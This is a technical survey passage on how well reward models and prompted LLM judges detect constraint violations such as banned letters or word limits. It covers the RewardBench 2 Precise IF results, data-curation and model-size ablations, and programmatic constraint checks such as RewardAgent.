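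In one task, the answers define armed robbery. A terse, very formal answer is right when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is right when the prompt asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A judge that always prefers the formal answer gets the first prompt right and the second wrong.

In this design, a judge can score above chance only by using the prompt, so favoring general polish doesn't help. A judge that ignores the prompt ranks the four answers in the same order every time, so it picks the right one for exactly 25% of prompts. It also gets exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right, because any preference that helps under one prompt hurts under another.

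The best of 24 judges was Qwen3-235B, a general language model that ranked all four answers at once and picked the right one 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, scored 49.16% and had the best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. If this reward model adapted perfectly to some prompts and ignored the others, it would have to adapt to between 32% and 40% of the prompts to get these scores.

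Adaptation is probably a matter of degree. Reward models' scores respond to a stated preference for style, but often too weakly to change which answer wins. Since each answer is right for one of the prompts, being better in general does not justify choosing the wrong one.

Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt in two ways. The scalar reward model ranked all four answers identically under all three phrasings in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Evidently, two judges with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much a prompt's exact wording affects their rankings.

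RMGAP is limited as evidence about checkable constraints because its prompts describe a reader or an occasion, and a program cannot check whether an answer suits teenagers, for example. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks. Without a human score, it is hard to know how far above 49% a good judge could get. Reward models also rank differently on RMGAP than on Precise IF. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 16 points on Precise IF but trails it by two points in pairwise accuracy on RMGAP.

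In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined how scores change when the original prompt is removed. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness. They scored the answers under their own prompts and again under a fixed instruction such as "Please respond."

Reward models' average scores for the answers to each prompt correlated with people's ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 when the models saw the real prompts, but only at −0.03 to 0.15 when they saw the fixed instruction instead. Their agreement with people on this measure therefore depended almost entirely on seeing the prompt, which is strong evidence that they don't score only the answer.

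Part of each score still depends on the answer alone. Even under the fixed instruction, answers to the same original prompt tended to get similar scores. The reward models no longer received the original prompt, so this similarity must come from something the answers share, such as topic or form.

These results concern average scores for whole prompts. A reward model could use the prompt to predict whether a request tends to get good answers without using it to choose between those answers. Rerunning Precise IF with the constraint deleted from each prompt would help show whether the constraint affects those choices.

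Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why small violations have little effect in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compare ordinary scalar reward models with implicit ones, which score an answer by how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than an earlier version was. Scalar reward models depend less on the exact tokens and more on the language model's internal representation of the answer, which helps them judge paraphrases.

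A representation that treats paraphrases as similar might also treat "gives off gas" and "gives out gas" as similar, even when the prompt bans the letter u. This is speculation, since Razin and colleagues did not test such constraints. Greater sensitivity to tokens also doesn't seem to be enough, since on RMGAP the scalar reward model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM gets 62.7% of pairs right, while its implicit counterpart gets 55.4%.

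But scalar reward models can learn to check an exact rule. Razin and colleagues trained one with a billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Each training pair contained one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the reward model preferred the valid route 98.0% of the time. A reward model can therefore check a strict requirement in a single pass without written reasoning, at least when that requirement is the only difference between the answers in training.

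### Is preferring polish a mistake?

A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer, and people may prefer a good answer that misses a minor constraint. If so, a reward model that picks the polished bread answer has predicted correctly, and the benchmark is measuring something other than people's preferences.

People sometimes prefer polish to compliance too. Zeng and colleagues observe that an engaging tone can sway human judges as well as language models. They also cite two earlier datasets of ordinary preferences, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, in which human annotators agreed only 66% and 63% of the time. Agreement reached 94% on LLMBar because it includes only pairs with an objective difference in instruction following. Ordinary preference data contains a lot of personal taste, and a reward model trained on it has to learn that taste too.

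People may also care about constraints but not check them. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one violates a constraint. If 15% of annotators notice the violation and always reject that answer, while the other 85% choose at random, the compliant answer wins 57.5% of the time. A reward model that fits this data perfectly scores the compliant answer higher by log(0.575 / 0.425), or 0.30, which is the weight in the toy model. Compliance gets a low weight here because most annotators missed the violation, even if all of them would have rejected the answer had they noticed.

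In that case, the reward model would correctly predict the annotators' choices but not what they would want on reflection. This matters because users may discover a violation later, when polish cannot make up for it. Someone who asks for a product description of at most 200 characters may like a longer one until the website rejects it. A program that reads a list of names in a fixed format may fail if the answer opens with a friendly sentence.

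Other constraints matter less. A person who asks for about 100 words would often accept 105. How serious a violation would be is often unclear from the prompt, so neither a person nor a reward model can always judge it. A fixed weight for compliance, whether high or low, would be wrong in many of these cases.

The defense is weaker for Precise IF and IF-RewardBench than for the bread example, because both benchmarks were designed to exclude cases where the noncompliant answer was better. In the remaining cases, people would have little reason to prefer the noncompliant answer. Yet the best dedicated reward model ranks only about 57% of IF-RewardBench pairs correctly. It may be reacting to differences that people would not regard as differences in quality.

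A preference study could show how much of the remaining gap reflects what people actually prefer. One group would choose between answers from Precise IF without being reminded of the constraint, and a second group would see the same answers with each violation marked. If the first group often chose noncompliant answers and the second rarely did, the main problem would be that annotators miss violations. If both groups often chose them, the benchmark would be stricter about constraints than its users are. If both groups nearly always chose the compliant answer, reward models would be failing to predict what people prefer.

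## Do model size, model family or training data decide the score?

INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion, yet the smaller model scores 24 points higher on Precise IF. The two also differ in their training data, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap. To find out, researchers have to train many reward models and change one thing at a time.

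### An experiment with 120 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran such an experiment when they built RewardBench 2. They trained about 120 scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five with 70 billion, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the number of epochs (complete passes through the data) and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

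A reward model can start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or from a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used both kinds of Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and of Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba. They also used Ai2's Tulu 3 models, which are Llama base models that Ai2 trained further. Tulu 8B has three versions, one saved after each stage of training: example answers (SFT), preferences (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL).

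The preference data came from the Tulu collection of 270,000 pairs, the Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs, or both. The table shows how changing one factor at a time affected the scores, which are percentages.

| Change | Starting model and data | RewardBench 2 average | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 70B | Llama Instruct, both collections | 72.8 → 76.1 | 44.4 → 41.9 |
| 8B to 70B | Tulu SFT, both collections | 68.2 → 72.2 | 38.8 → 36.9 |
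| 8B to 70B | Tulu SFT, Tulu collection only | 63.5 → 66.2 | 35.6 → 32.5 |
| Base to Instruct | Llama 8B, both collections | 64.9 → 72.8 | 36.2 → 44.4 |
| Base to Instruct | Qwen 7B, both collections | 68.2 → 73.3 | 36.2 → 44.4 |

Each figure comes from the best of several training runs, apparently the one with the highest average over all six parts of the benchmark. A run with a lower average may have done better on Precise IF.

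### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

The average rises by three or four points with size, but Precise IF falls slightly in all three comparisons, by three, four and five prompts out of 160. Two scores near 42% can differ by about 11 points by chance, so these falls aren't evidence that size does harm, and they don't rule out a benefit of a few points. The 8B models also had an advantage because the researchers tried far more settings at 8B and ran only the best ones at 70B. They did this because one epoch took 64 GPU hours for an 8B model and 1,280 for a 70B model.

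Size helped most on other parts of the benchmark. Factuality rose by 5 to 8 points, Math by 3 to 10, and Ties, which tests whether a reward model scores equally correct answers alike, by 12 to 23, but Focus fell by 4 to 11. Focus and Precise IF both depend on comparing the answer with the exact request, while Factuality and Math depend more on knowledge and skill, which a larger language model probably has more of.

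Larger reward models from other developers don't score higher either. In both versions of Skywork-Reward and in the QRM series, the 27B Gemma model scores two to three points lower on Precise IF than the 8B Llama model. These pairs differ in model family as well as size, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

### Does the starting model matter?

Starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model raised Precise IF by 13 prompts (8.1 points) for both Llama and Qwen. Neither gain exceeds the 11-point margin. Their average would just exceed the margin for two comparisons, about eight points, if the two comparisons had used different prompts. The three Tulu versions, at 38.8%, 38.8% and 40.0%, also beat the Llama base model they come from. The starting model therefore likely affects the score, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

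Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities a language model gains in later training carry over to the reward model. This is plausible for constraints, because a model that has practiced writing under a word limit may represent the limit internally, and preference training could then use that representation. The Tulu results offer little support for the narrower idea that the stages after SFT help, since those two stages raised the score by only two prompts.

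A starting model that produces a high-scoring reward model can still be a bad choice when that reward model is used to train a language model. The researchers used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with reinforcement learning. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2, but Tulu's average over nine tasks barely changed, from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model built on Tulu itself, with the same data and settings, scored 67.9% but raised Tulu's average to 60.4. In best-of-N sampling, the Llama-based reward model did better than the Tulu-based one.

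### Does the preference data matter?

The next table gives the Precise IF scores for each starting model and data collection, again as percentages.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 33.1 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 35.0 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 31.9 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
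| *Average* | *36.1* | *37.1* | *41.3* |

Choosing Tulu or Skywork data hardly changes the average score on constraints, but it matters a lot on other parts of the benchmark. Across the same five starting models, the average on Factuality is 73% with Tulu data and 62% with Skywork data, while on Focus it is 74% with Tulu data and 89% with Skywork data. Models seem to learn little about constraints from either collection.

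Using both collections adds four or five points on average, mostly because Qwen's score rises from 31.9% to 44.4%. That gain of 12.5 points, or 20 prompts, exceeds the 11-point margin. But it also depends on which training run represents the Tulu data. The reward model had an overall average of 63.7 and a Precise IF score of 31.9% after two epochs, compared with 63.4 and 38.1% after one. The comparison uses the two-epoch run because its overall average was 0.3 points higher. With the one-epoch run, the gain over the Tulu data would have been six points, well within the margin.

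Precise IF was similarly unstable when the researchers trained Tulu 8B SFT on the Tulu data with nine combinations of learning rate and epochs. Scores ranged from 31.2% to 41.2%. (The table's column headings seem to be in the wrong order, but one column matches the Precise IF scores given elsewhere in the paper.) Most of the differences between starting models and data collections are smaller than this ten-point range.

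Longer training may lower Precise IF scores, though the evidence is weak. Malik and colleagues trained five combinations of starting model, data and learning rate for one, two and three epochs each. In all five, Precise IF was lower after three epochs than after one, by three to nine prompts, and Focus was higher. The average Precise IF score fell from 38% to 34%, while the average Focus score rose from 64% to 72%. Repeated training on ordinary preferences may therefore make a reward model better at judging whether a response is on topic without making it better at checking constraints. However, all five Precise IF comparisons use the same 160 prompts, so the fall could still be chance.

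None of the 18 combinations of model size, starting model and training data in the paper's main comparison scores above 45.0% on Precise IF, so no choice in the tested range comes close to solving the problem.

### 26 million curated pairs

A much larger change in the data did make a difference, at least for one model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of them. The paper's main concern was the labels, which often came from automatic methods with little checking.

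The team began with 80,000 pairs from its earlier collection. For each pair, language models described the kind of task, how objective the choice was, what qualities the user would want in an answer, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators, who could use search engines and language models, corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. Together, fewer than 20 annotators made roughly 100,000 judgments over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week.

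The first stage then ran in eight rounds. In each one, the team trained a reward model and tested it on the human-labeled pairs to find its weak spots. For every human-labeled pair, the team retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The team retrieved one similar pair when the reward model gave the right choice a probability of 0.9, four when the probability was 0.6, and eight when the model chose wrongly. A group of language models labeled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. This stage produced about a million pairs.

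In the second stage, two reward models filtered the remaining pairs without further human work. The first was the best model from the first stage, and the second was trained only on human-checked pairs. The team kept a pair if the second model agreed with its original label and either the first model or the language models did too. In random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of the cases it marked for swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

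The resulting models all used the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives their scores as percentages. The last column shows RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the richer style.

| Starting model | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2 average | Precise IF | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 46.2 | 67.9 |
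| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 49.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 45.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 66.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra data | 97.8 | 86.5 | 67.8 | 93.5 |

The developers reported these figures, but Wen and colleagues ran the main Llama 3.1 8B model themselves and got 64.4% on Precise IF, so its high score is reproducible.

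Among the Qwen models, Precise IF scores rise slowly with size. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores nine points higher on Precise IF, compared with 17 points higher on the RewardBench 2 average. The smallest scores 40.0% on Precise IF, three fewer correct prompts than INF-ORM, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

The Llama models behave differently. Their Precise IF score does not improve from one to three billion parameters, but it rises 21 points from three to eight billion. The three-billion model resists rich style better than the one-billion model, scoring ten points higher on the hard setting of RM-Bench. So a weaker preference for rich style did not by itself improve the Precise IF score.

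Llama 3.1 8B also beats Qwen3 8B by 17 points with the same training data and almost the same size. This lead is larger than the sampling margin and is the clearest effect of model family in these results. On the other five parts of RewardBench 2, the Llama model leads by one to eight points.

It isn't clear why Llama did so much better. It may be because the first stage selected data to correct the mistakes of a particular reward model. The team's scaling experiments used an early version of the Llama 3.1 8B reward model, and if the selection did too, the data would suit that model best. This is a guess, and Gemma 2 9B also did well with the curated data, reaching a RewardBench 2 average of 78.1%, the same as Qwen3 8B. The paper doesn't give Gemma's Precise IF score.

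The effect of the data is even larger when the starting model is fixed. Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the older Skywork collection and got 38.1%, or 44.4% when they added the Tulu collection. The same starting model scores 66.2% after training on the 26 million pairs. The two teams used different training settings, but these would have to affect the score far more than they did in the nine Tulu runs to explain a gap of 22 to 28 points.

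The same data helped Qwen much less. Qwen3 8B scores 49.1% with it, about five points more than Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores with the two small collections (44.4%), even though Qwen3 is a newer model. Good data therefore seems to explain only part of the difference in scores.

### More pairs or better labels?

More data alone did not improve the models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared reward models trained on each of about 40 public datasets with one trained on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4% of the best model trained on a single dataset. The gain that Malik and colleagues saw from combining two collections may not continue as more are added.

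Better labels helped a lot. In an experiment with an early version of the data, eight rounds of unfiltered data raised the average score from 70.0% to 72.2%. Human-guided filtering, combined with swapping labels where the original choice seemed wrong, raised it to 83.0%. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human examples, raised it to about 74%. An 8B model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat INF-ORM's average on six benchmarks.

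The results of these experiments are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show which part of the process improved Precise IF. The descriptions of what the user wants are a good candidate, because an annotator who reads that the answer must stay under 100 words is more likely to count the words. In another of the team's experiments, annotations from people who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and 3.2 points with the full set of rules and tools.

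A high score could also mean that the training data contained the test. The team removed every pair that shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences as short as five and found no real overlap. These checks would catch copied prompts but not different prompts with the same kinds of constraint. Learning from such prompts would be legitimate, but it could help explain why the model scores so much higher on Precise IF than on IF-RewardBench.

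### Size in prompted judges

Size does help general language models when they check a list of constraints one by one. Wen and colleagues tested two sizes of model from each of three families. The table shows Kendall's tau on IF-RewardBench with and without the list, best-of-4 accuracy on Precise IF, and pairwise accuracy on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answer often responds to a different request.

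| Family and sizes | Tau with list | Tau without list | Precise IF (%) | LLMBar, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B → 70B | 0.089 → 0.238 | 0.000 → 0.054 | 33.1 → 38.1 | 43.9 → 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.094 → 0.181 | 0.041 → 0.048 | 29.4 → 41.9 | 61.1 → 70.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B → 32B | 0.230 → 0.285 | 0.097 → 0.129 | 40.0 → 38.1 | 78.7 → 82.1 |

When the judge has the list, the larger model does better in all three families. Without it, the gains from size shrink to between 0.007 and 0.054. Ties aside, a gain of 0.054 means the larger model correctly ranks fewer than three additional pairs in 100. On Precise IF, where the judge also has no list, only the Qwen 2.5 models gain more than the sampling margin.

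So prompted judges and scalar reward models both gain little from size when they judge whole answers against constraints. Size clearly helps prompted judges with a narrower task that scalar reward models can't do. The Llama result on LLMBar shows that size can also help a great deal with whole answers when the fault is large.

The two F1 scores suggest that the larger models wrongly flag far fewer constraints as broken but still miss most violations. By the same rough method as before, Llama 3.1 8B catches about 31% of the violations, but only 29% of its flags are correct. Flagging constraints at random would be right almost as often, since about 25% of all constraints are broken. Llama 3.3 70B catches about 25% of the violations, and 51% of its flags are correct. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger model catches about 17% of the violations, compared with 11% for the smaller one, and 45% of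 its flags are correct, compared with 23%.

The two Llama models differ in release (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size, so the larger one may also have had better training. A newer release can matter more than size. With the list, Qwen 3 8B scores 0.230, while the nine times larger Qwen 2.5 72B scores only 0.181. Models of equal size can also differ widely. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model that reasons before answering, gets 53.1% on Precise IF, 15 points more than Qwen 3 32B.

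### Are prompted judges better than trained ones?

Without a list of constraints, Gemini 3 Flash has a tau of 0.513 on IF-RewardBench, far above the 0.133 of the best scalar reward model. Generative models trained specifically to judge score lower than that scalar model, from 0.020 for M-Prometheus-14B to 0.072 for RRM-32B. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B gets 90.9% on the original RewardBench but has a tau of only 0.052 on IF-RewardBench, so it falls at least as steeply as the scalar models do.

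It would be easy to conclude that prompting a general model works better than training a judge. But Gemini 3 Flash differs from the dedicated judges in much more than its type. Google has not published its size or training data. A fairer comparison is between a reward model and a general model from the same family, and there the result is reversed:

- Llama 3.1 8B has a tau of 0.000 as a prompted judge, while the Skywork reward model built on it has 0.133. On Precise IF, the scores are 33.1% and 64.4%.
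- Llama 3.3 70B has a tau of 0.054 as a prompted judge. The reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 70B has 0.124. On Precise IF, they score 38.1% and 38.8%.
- Qwen 2.5 72B has a tau of 0.048 as a prompted judge, and LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B has 0.081.

Training a judge on preferences therefore did no harm in these families and sometimes helped a lot. The prompted models scored lower despite two advantages. They were instructed to put instruction following first, and they compared two answers at a time, while a scalar reward model scores each answer separately.

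At 32 billion parameters, the general models QwQ-32B (tau of 0.178) and Qwen 3 32B (0.129) both score higher than the dedicated reward models RRM-32B and RM-R1. The dedicated models started from different language models, so their training as judges isn't necessarily the cause of the gap. Written reasoning doesn't explain the gap, because RRM-32B and RM-R1 reason too, and GLM-4.6 still scored higher than every dedicated reward model when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

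The strongest general models probably lead because of their training. Their lead is too large to come mainly from the prompt or the pairwise format, since Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had both advantages and scored close to zero. Which part of the training matters is unknown, because the developers publish so little about it.

### Why a larger reward model might not help

One explanation is that the labels limit what a reward model of any size can learn. In the earlier example, 15% of annotators noticed a violation, and the compliant answer won 57.5% of the comparisons. If a reward model gives the compliant answer a lead of g, its average loss on such pairs is

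0.575 log(1 + e^−g) + 0.425 log(1 + e^g)

This loss is lowest, at about 0.68, when g is 0.30. A reward model that gave the compliant answer a lead of 2 would have a loss of 0.98, and training would reduce the lead. A model with 70 billion parameters may detect the violation more reliably than one with 8 billion, but both learn to give it little weight. If 90% of the labels favored the compliant answer, the lead with the lowest loss would be log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, and a constraint could outweigh a large difference in polish.

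This would explain why increasing model size did not improve Precise IF scores in the experiment by Malik and colleagues, while better labels raised an 8B model's score by more than 20 points. A general model that checks a list is asked directly whether each constraint is met instead of being fitted to such labels, so better reading and counting can improve its verdict.

But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because all the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* learned from the same improved labels and most still score below 50%. Scores jump 21 points between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because small models can't detect violations reliably enough to learn from the labels. If that were the reason, though, Qwen3 8B should have made a similar jump, and it didn't.

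Training a 70B reward model on the 26 million pairs would be a good test of whether labels were the main limit before. If they were, size should now matter more, and the larger model should clearly beat Llama 3.1 8B's 66.2%. The Skywork team left out models of that size because they cost more to train and are less practical to use. Training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on only the pairs that contain explicit constraints would be cheaper and show whether Qwen has trouble with constraints in particular.

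Published results that separate size, family and training data seem to cover only models released before March 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still evaluate on the constraint prompts in RewardBench 2, called Precise IF. *Beyond Rubrics* sets aside 100 prompts from each part of the benchmark to develop its method, which leaves 60 of the 160 Precise IF prompts for the test. At a score near 42%, the margin of error with 60 prompts is about 12 points either way, too wide to detect most of the differences between starting models or training datasets.

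## What happens when constraint checks are added to the judge?

If a reward model misses a stray letter u, or detects it but gives it too little weight, developers can have a program judge that constraint instead. Precise IF and IFEval come with a verifier function for every constraint. Ordinary users don't supply these functions, so a practical system has to find the constraints in the prompt and write its own checks. Peng and colleagues built such a system, RewardAgent, alongside their IFBench test. RewardAgent leaves an existing reward model unchanged and adds the results of separate checks to the model's score.

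### How RewardAgent works

The base reward model is ArmoRM, and a general language model does the rest of the work. One version of RewardAgent uses GPT-4o mini. The other uses Llama 3 8B Instruct, except that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B handles the constraints, because writing checks takes more programming skill. For the prompt "Why does bread rise? Answer without the letter u", the system would proceed as follows:

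1. The language model reads the prompt and decides which checks it needs. A constraint check is for requirements such as length, keywords or format, and a factuality check is for prompts whose answers are likely to contain factual claims. The bread prompt probably needs both.
2. The language model lists the constraints, one per line, ignoring the main task and any unstated rules. Here the list has one line, about the banned letter.
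3. For each constraint, the language model writes a Python function that reads an answer and returns true or false.
4. The system runs the function. If Python reports an error, the language model receives the error message with the code and writes a corrected version.
5. The constraint score is the share of checks that the answer passes.

Step 4 repairs code that crashes but not code that tests the wrong thing. For example, a function that looks only for a lower-case u would run without an error but miss a capital U.

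The factuality check takes two answers, picks out a claim on which they disagree, gathers evidence from the language model's own knowledge or a web search, and scores both answers. The total is

reward = λ × ArmoRM score + w₁ × constraint score + w₂ × factuality score

Peng and colleagues set λ and both values of w to 1.0. The sum omits any check that the system did not select in the first step.

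Suppose the two bread answers get the same factuality score, so that it cannot affect the choice. With the invented base scores used earlier, the totals are:

| | Base score | Constraint score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished answer | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Plain answer | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The check cancels the polished answer's lead and leaves a tie. The plain answer would win if the lead were 0.5, and the polished one would win if it were 1.5. Whether a weight of 1.0 is large or small therefore depends on the spread of the base scores, which Peng and colleagues do not report for ArmoRM. Multiplying all of ArmoRM's scores by ten would leave its own rankings unchanged but make the checks almost irrelevant.

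Averaging the checks also makes each violation count for less as a prompt adds constraints. Suppose the bread prompt also asks for at most 80 words, an easy constraint that both answers satisfy. The polished answer now passes one check out of two, which halves its penalty and raises its total to 2.5, so it beats the plain answer, which stays at 2.0. IFBench prompts have three to five constraints, so a single violation there lowers an answer's total by less than a full point.

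### What the checks changed

The table shows pairwise accuracy on IFBench, in percent. The last column is accuracy over all 444 pairs. For the first two rows, this figure can be calculated from the other columns.

| Judge | 3 or more constraints broken | 2 broken | 1 broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 70.2 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
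| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 70.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 75.5 |

The constraint checks helped most on pairs with a single violation, where the two answers differ least. With GPT-4o mini, RewardAgent gets 56 more pairs right than ArmoRM alone, and 49 of them are single-violation pairs. The gain on those pairs is 18.5 points, far outside the margin of error of about eight points.

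RewardAgent does better when the losing answer breaks one constraint than when it breaks two, which is odd because two violations should be easier to find. The factuality score may be partly responsible. When the factuality check could search the web, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on pairs with two violations and fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on pairs with three or more. The method of looking up facts should have little to do with whether an answer keeps to a word limit, so the results for these two smaller groups are not very stable.

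To find out which parts of the system mattered, Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a direct score from the language model. For the GPT-4o mini version, replacing only the constraint check lowered the overall IFBench score from 75.5% to 60.4%. Replacing only the factuality check lowered it to 73.6%, and replacing both lowered it to 58.8%.

The last figure, 58.8%, is the accuracy of ArmoRM's score combined with GPT-4o mini's direct judgment of each answer. ArmoRM alone gets about 63% and GPT-4o mini alone gets 56%, so adding GPT-4o mini's judgment made ArmoRM's choices worse. The full system is 17 points more accurate than this combination and about 13 points more accurate than ArmoRM alone. The Llama version is only four points more accurate than ArmoRM alone, and it does slightly worse than ArmoRM on pairs with two or more violations.

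These results are little help in determining whether ArmoRM misses violations or gives them too little weight, because RewardAgent corrects for both faults: its program detects the violation, and its formula gives it a fixed weight. Researchers could separate the two by giving ArmoRM information about the violation instead of adding a number, for instance a note beside each answer stating whether it contains the letter u. The main problem would be detection if ArmoRM then chose correctly much more often, or the weight if the note made little difference.

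When GPT-4o mini judges whole answers, it gets 51.9% of the single-violation pairs right, hardly better than guessing. Yet the same model can extract the constraints from the same prompts and write programs that find many of the violations. When judging a whole answer, it may not identify the constraints, or it may identify them but check them badly without a program.

Adding a factuality check also appears to reduce the effect of style. In RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the richer style, ArmoRM picks the right answer in 34.6% of pairs, while RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini does so in 60.2%. Richer style still raises the part of RewardAgent's score that comes from ArmoRM, but a factual error lowers another part, so the wrong answer wins less often.

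### Where programs go wrong

RewardAgent still gets about a quarter of the IFBench pairs wrong. Its first step causes some of these errors, since accuracy rose to 77.5% when RewardAgent always used the constraint check and nothing else. IFBench also includes constraints on content and style, which programs cannot check, and as many as a fifth of its labels may be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, scored about 80% by only comparing the two answers, so a strong enough judge can do about as well on this test as an older system with added programs.

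When a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, a faulty check does harm mainly if it treats them differently for a bad reason, such as rejecting the required closing sentence because it is in bold. If the check always returns false, both answers lose the same amount and their order stays the same, though the check still dilutes the others, as the easy word limit did for the bread prompt. A stricter design would discard every answer that fails a check and let ArmoRM choose among the rest. Polish could then never make up for a violation, but one badly written check could eliminate the best answer.

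The extra computation depends on what the system checks. The functions that check constraints depend only on the prompt, so the language model can write them once, and running them on any number of answers takes almost no computation. Factuality takes more because RewardAgent checks it by comparing answers in pairs.

### Scoring soft constraints one at a time

A model has to judge constraints that no program can test, but it can judge them one at a time. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Beyond the Trade-off*. Programs checked 23 types of hard constraint, such as JSON format, and a small trained classifier estimated the probability that an answer met each of 25 types of soft constraint, such as imitating a particular author. The reward was the average score across all the constraints in the prompt.

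The classifier's training data needed no human labels. A language model answered a series of prompts, each adding one constraint to the last. For example, one prompt might be "Explain why bread rises" and the next "Explain why bread rises in the voice of a pirate". The answer to the second prompt probably meets the pirate constraint, so it becomes a positive example, while the answer to the first almost certainly doesn't, so it becomes a negative one. These labels are sometimes wrong, but people's rankings of a sample agreed with them at a Kendall's tau of 0.94.

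Ren and colleagues then compared several judges on 50 hand-labeled groups. Each group had an instruction with five constraints, plus five answers that met one, two, three, four and five of the constraints, respectively.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Seconds per group |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompted to check each constraint | 0.732 | 35.7 |
| IF-Verifier-7B, prompted to check each constraint | 0.612 | 7.4 |
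| Reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss | 0.488 | 0.4 |
| Classifier by Ren and colleagues | 0.612 | 0.3 |

Ignoring ties, the classifier ranks about 81% of the pairs correctly and the Bradley–Terry model about 74%, at nearly the same speed. Neither writes out reasoning, so a single pass is enough to judge constraints better than an ordinary reward model does. But the classifier learned to predict whether an answer meets a constraint instead of which answer is better, and it receives the constraint separately instead of having to find it in the prompt. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributes to the gap. With only 50 groups, the size of the gap is also uncertain.

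The two prompted judges in the table write out text, which makes them slow for training, where a model may have to score hundreds of thousands of answers. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), the team behind IF-RewardBench, tried to reduce the computation such judges need. They trained one model to turn an instruction into a list of constraints and another to write a critique of an answer for each constraint. They filtered the critiques in several stages before training on them, then trained the critic further on preferences at the level of single constraints. They report that the critic evaluates answers better than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, and that language models trained with its scores improve substantially with less computation than other strong critics require. Outperforming Gemini 3 Pro is a strong claim, because it had the highest tau of any model the team tested with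 a list of constraints on IF-RewardBench. If the result holds on tests from other groups, it would suggest that judges can learn to check constraints much better than they do after general training alone.

Rubrics apply the same idea to quality as well as constraints. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, which can include both explaining what yeast does and avoiding the letter u. AdvancedIF, by He and colleagues, uses rubrics for both testing and reinforcement learning. A rubric can cover more than a set of programs can, but a language model has to mark most of the items, and that model may miss violations as other judges do.

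### Telling the judge what matters

Another approach changes how much weight the judge gives compliance, without adding checks. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative judge that reads a written principle along with the prompt and the answers. One principle favors clear, concise language without jargon, and another favors detailed answers with relevant examples. The judge writes out its reasoning, scores every answer and ranks them. Changing the principle can reverse the ranking of the same answers.

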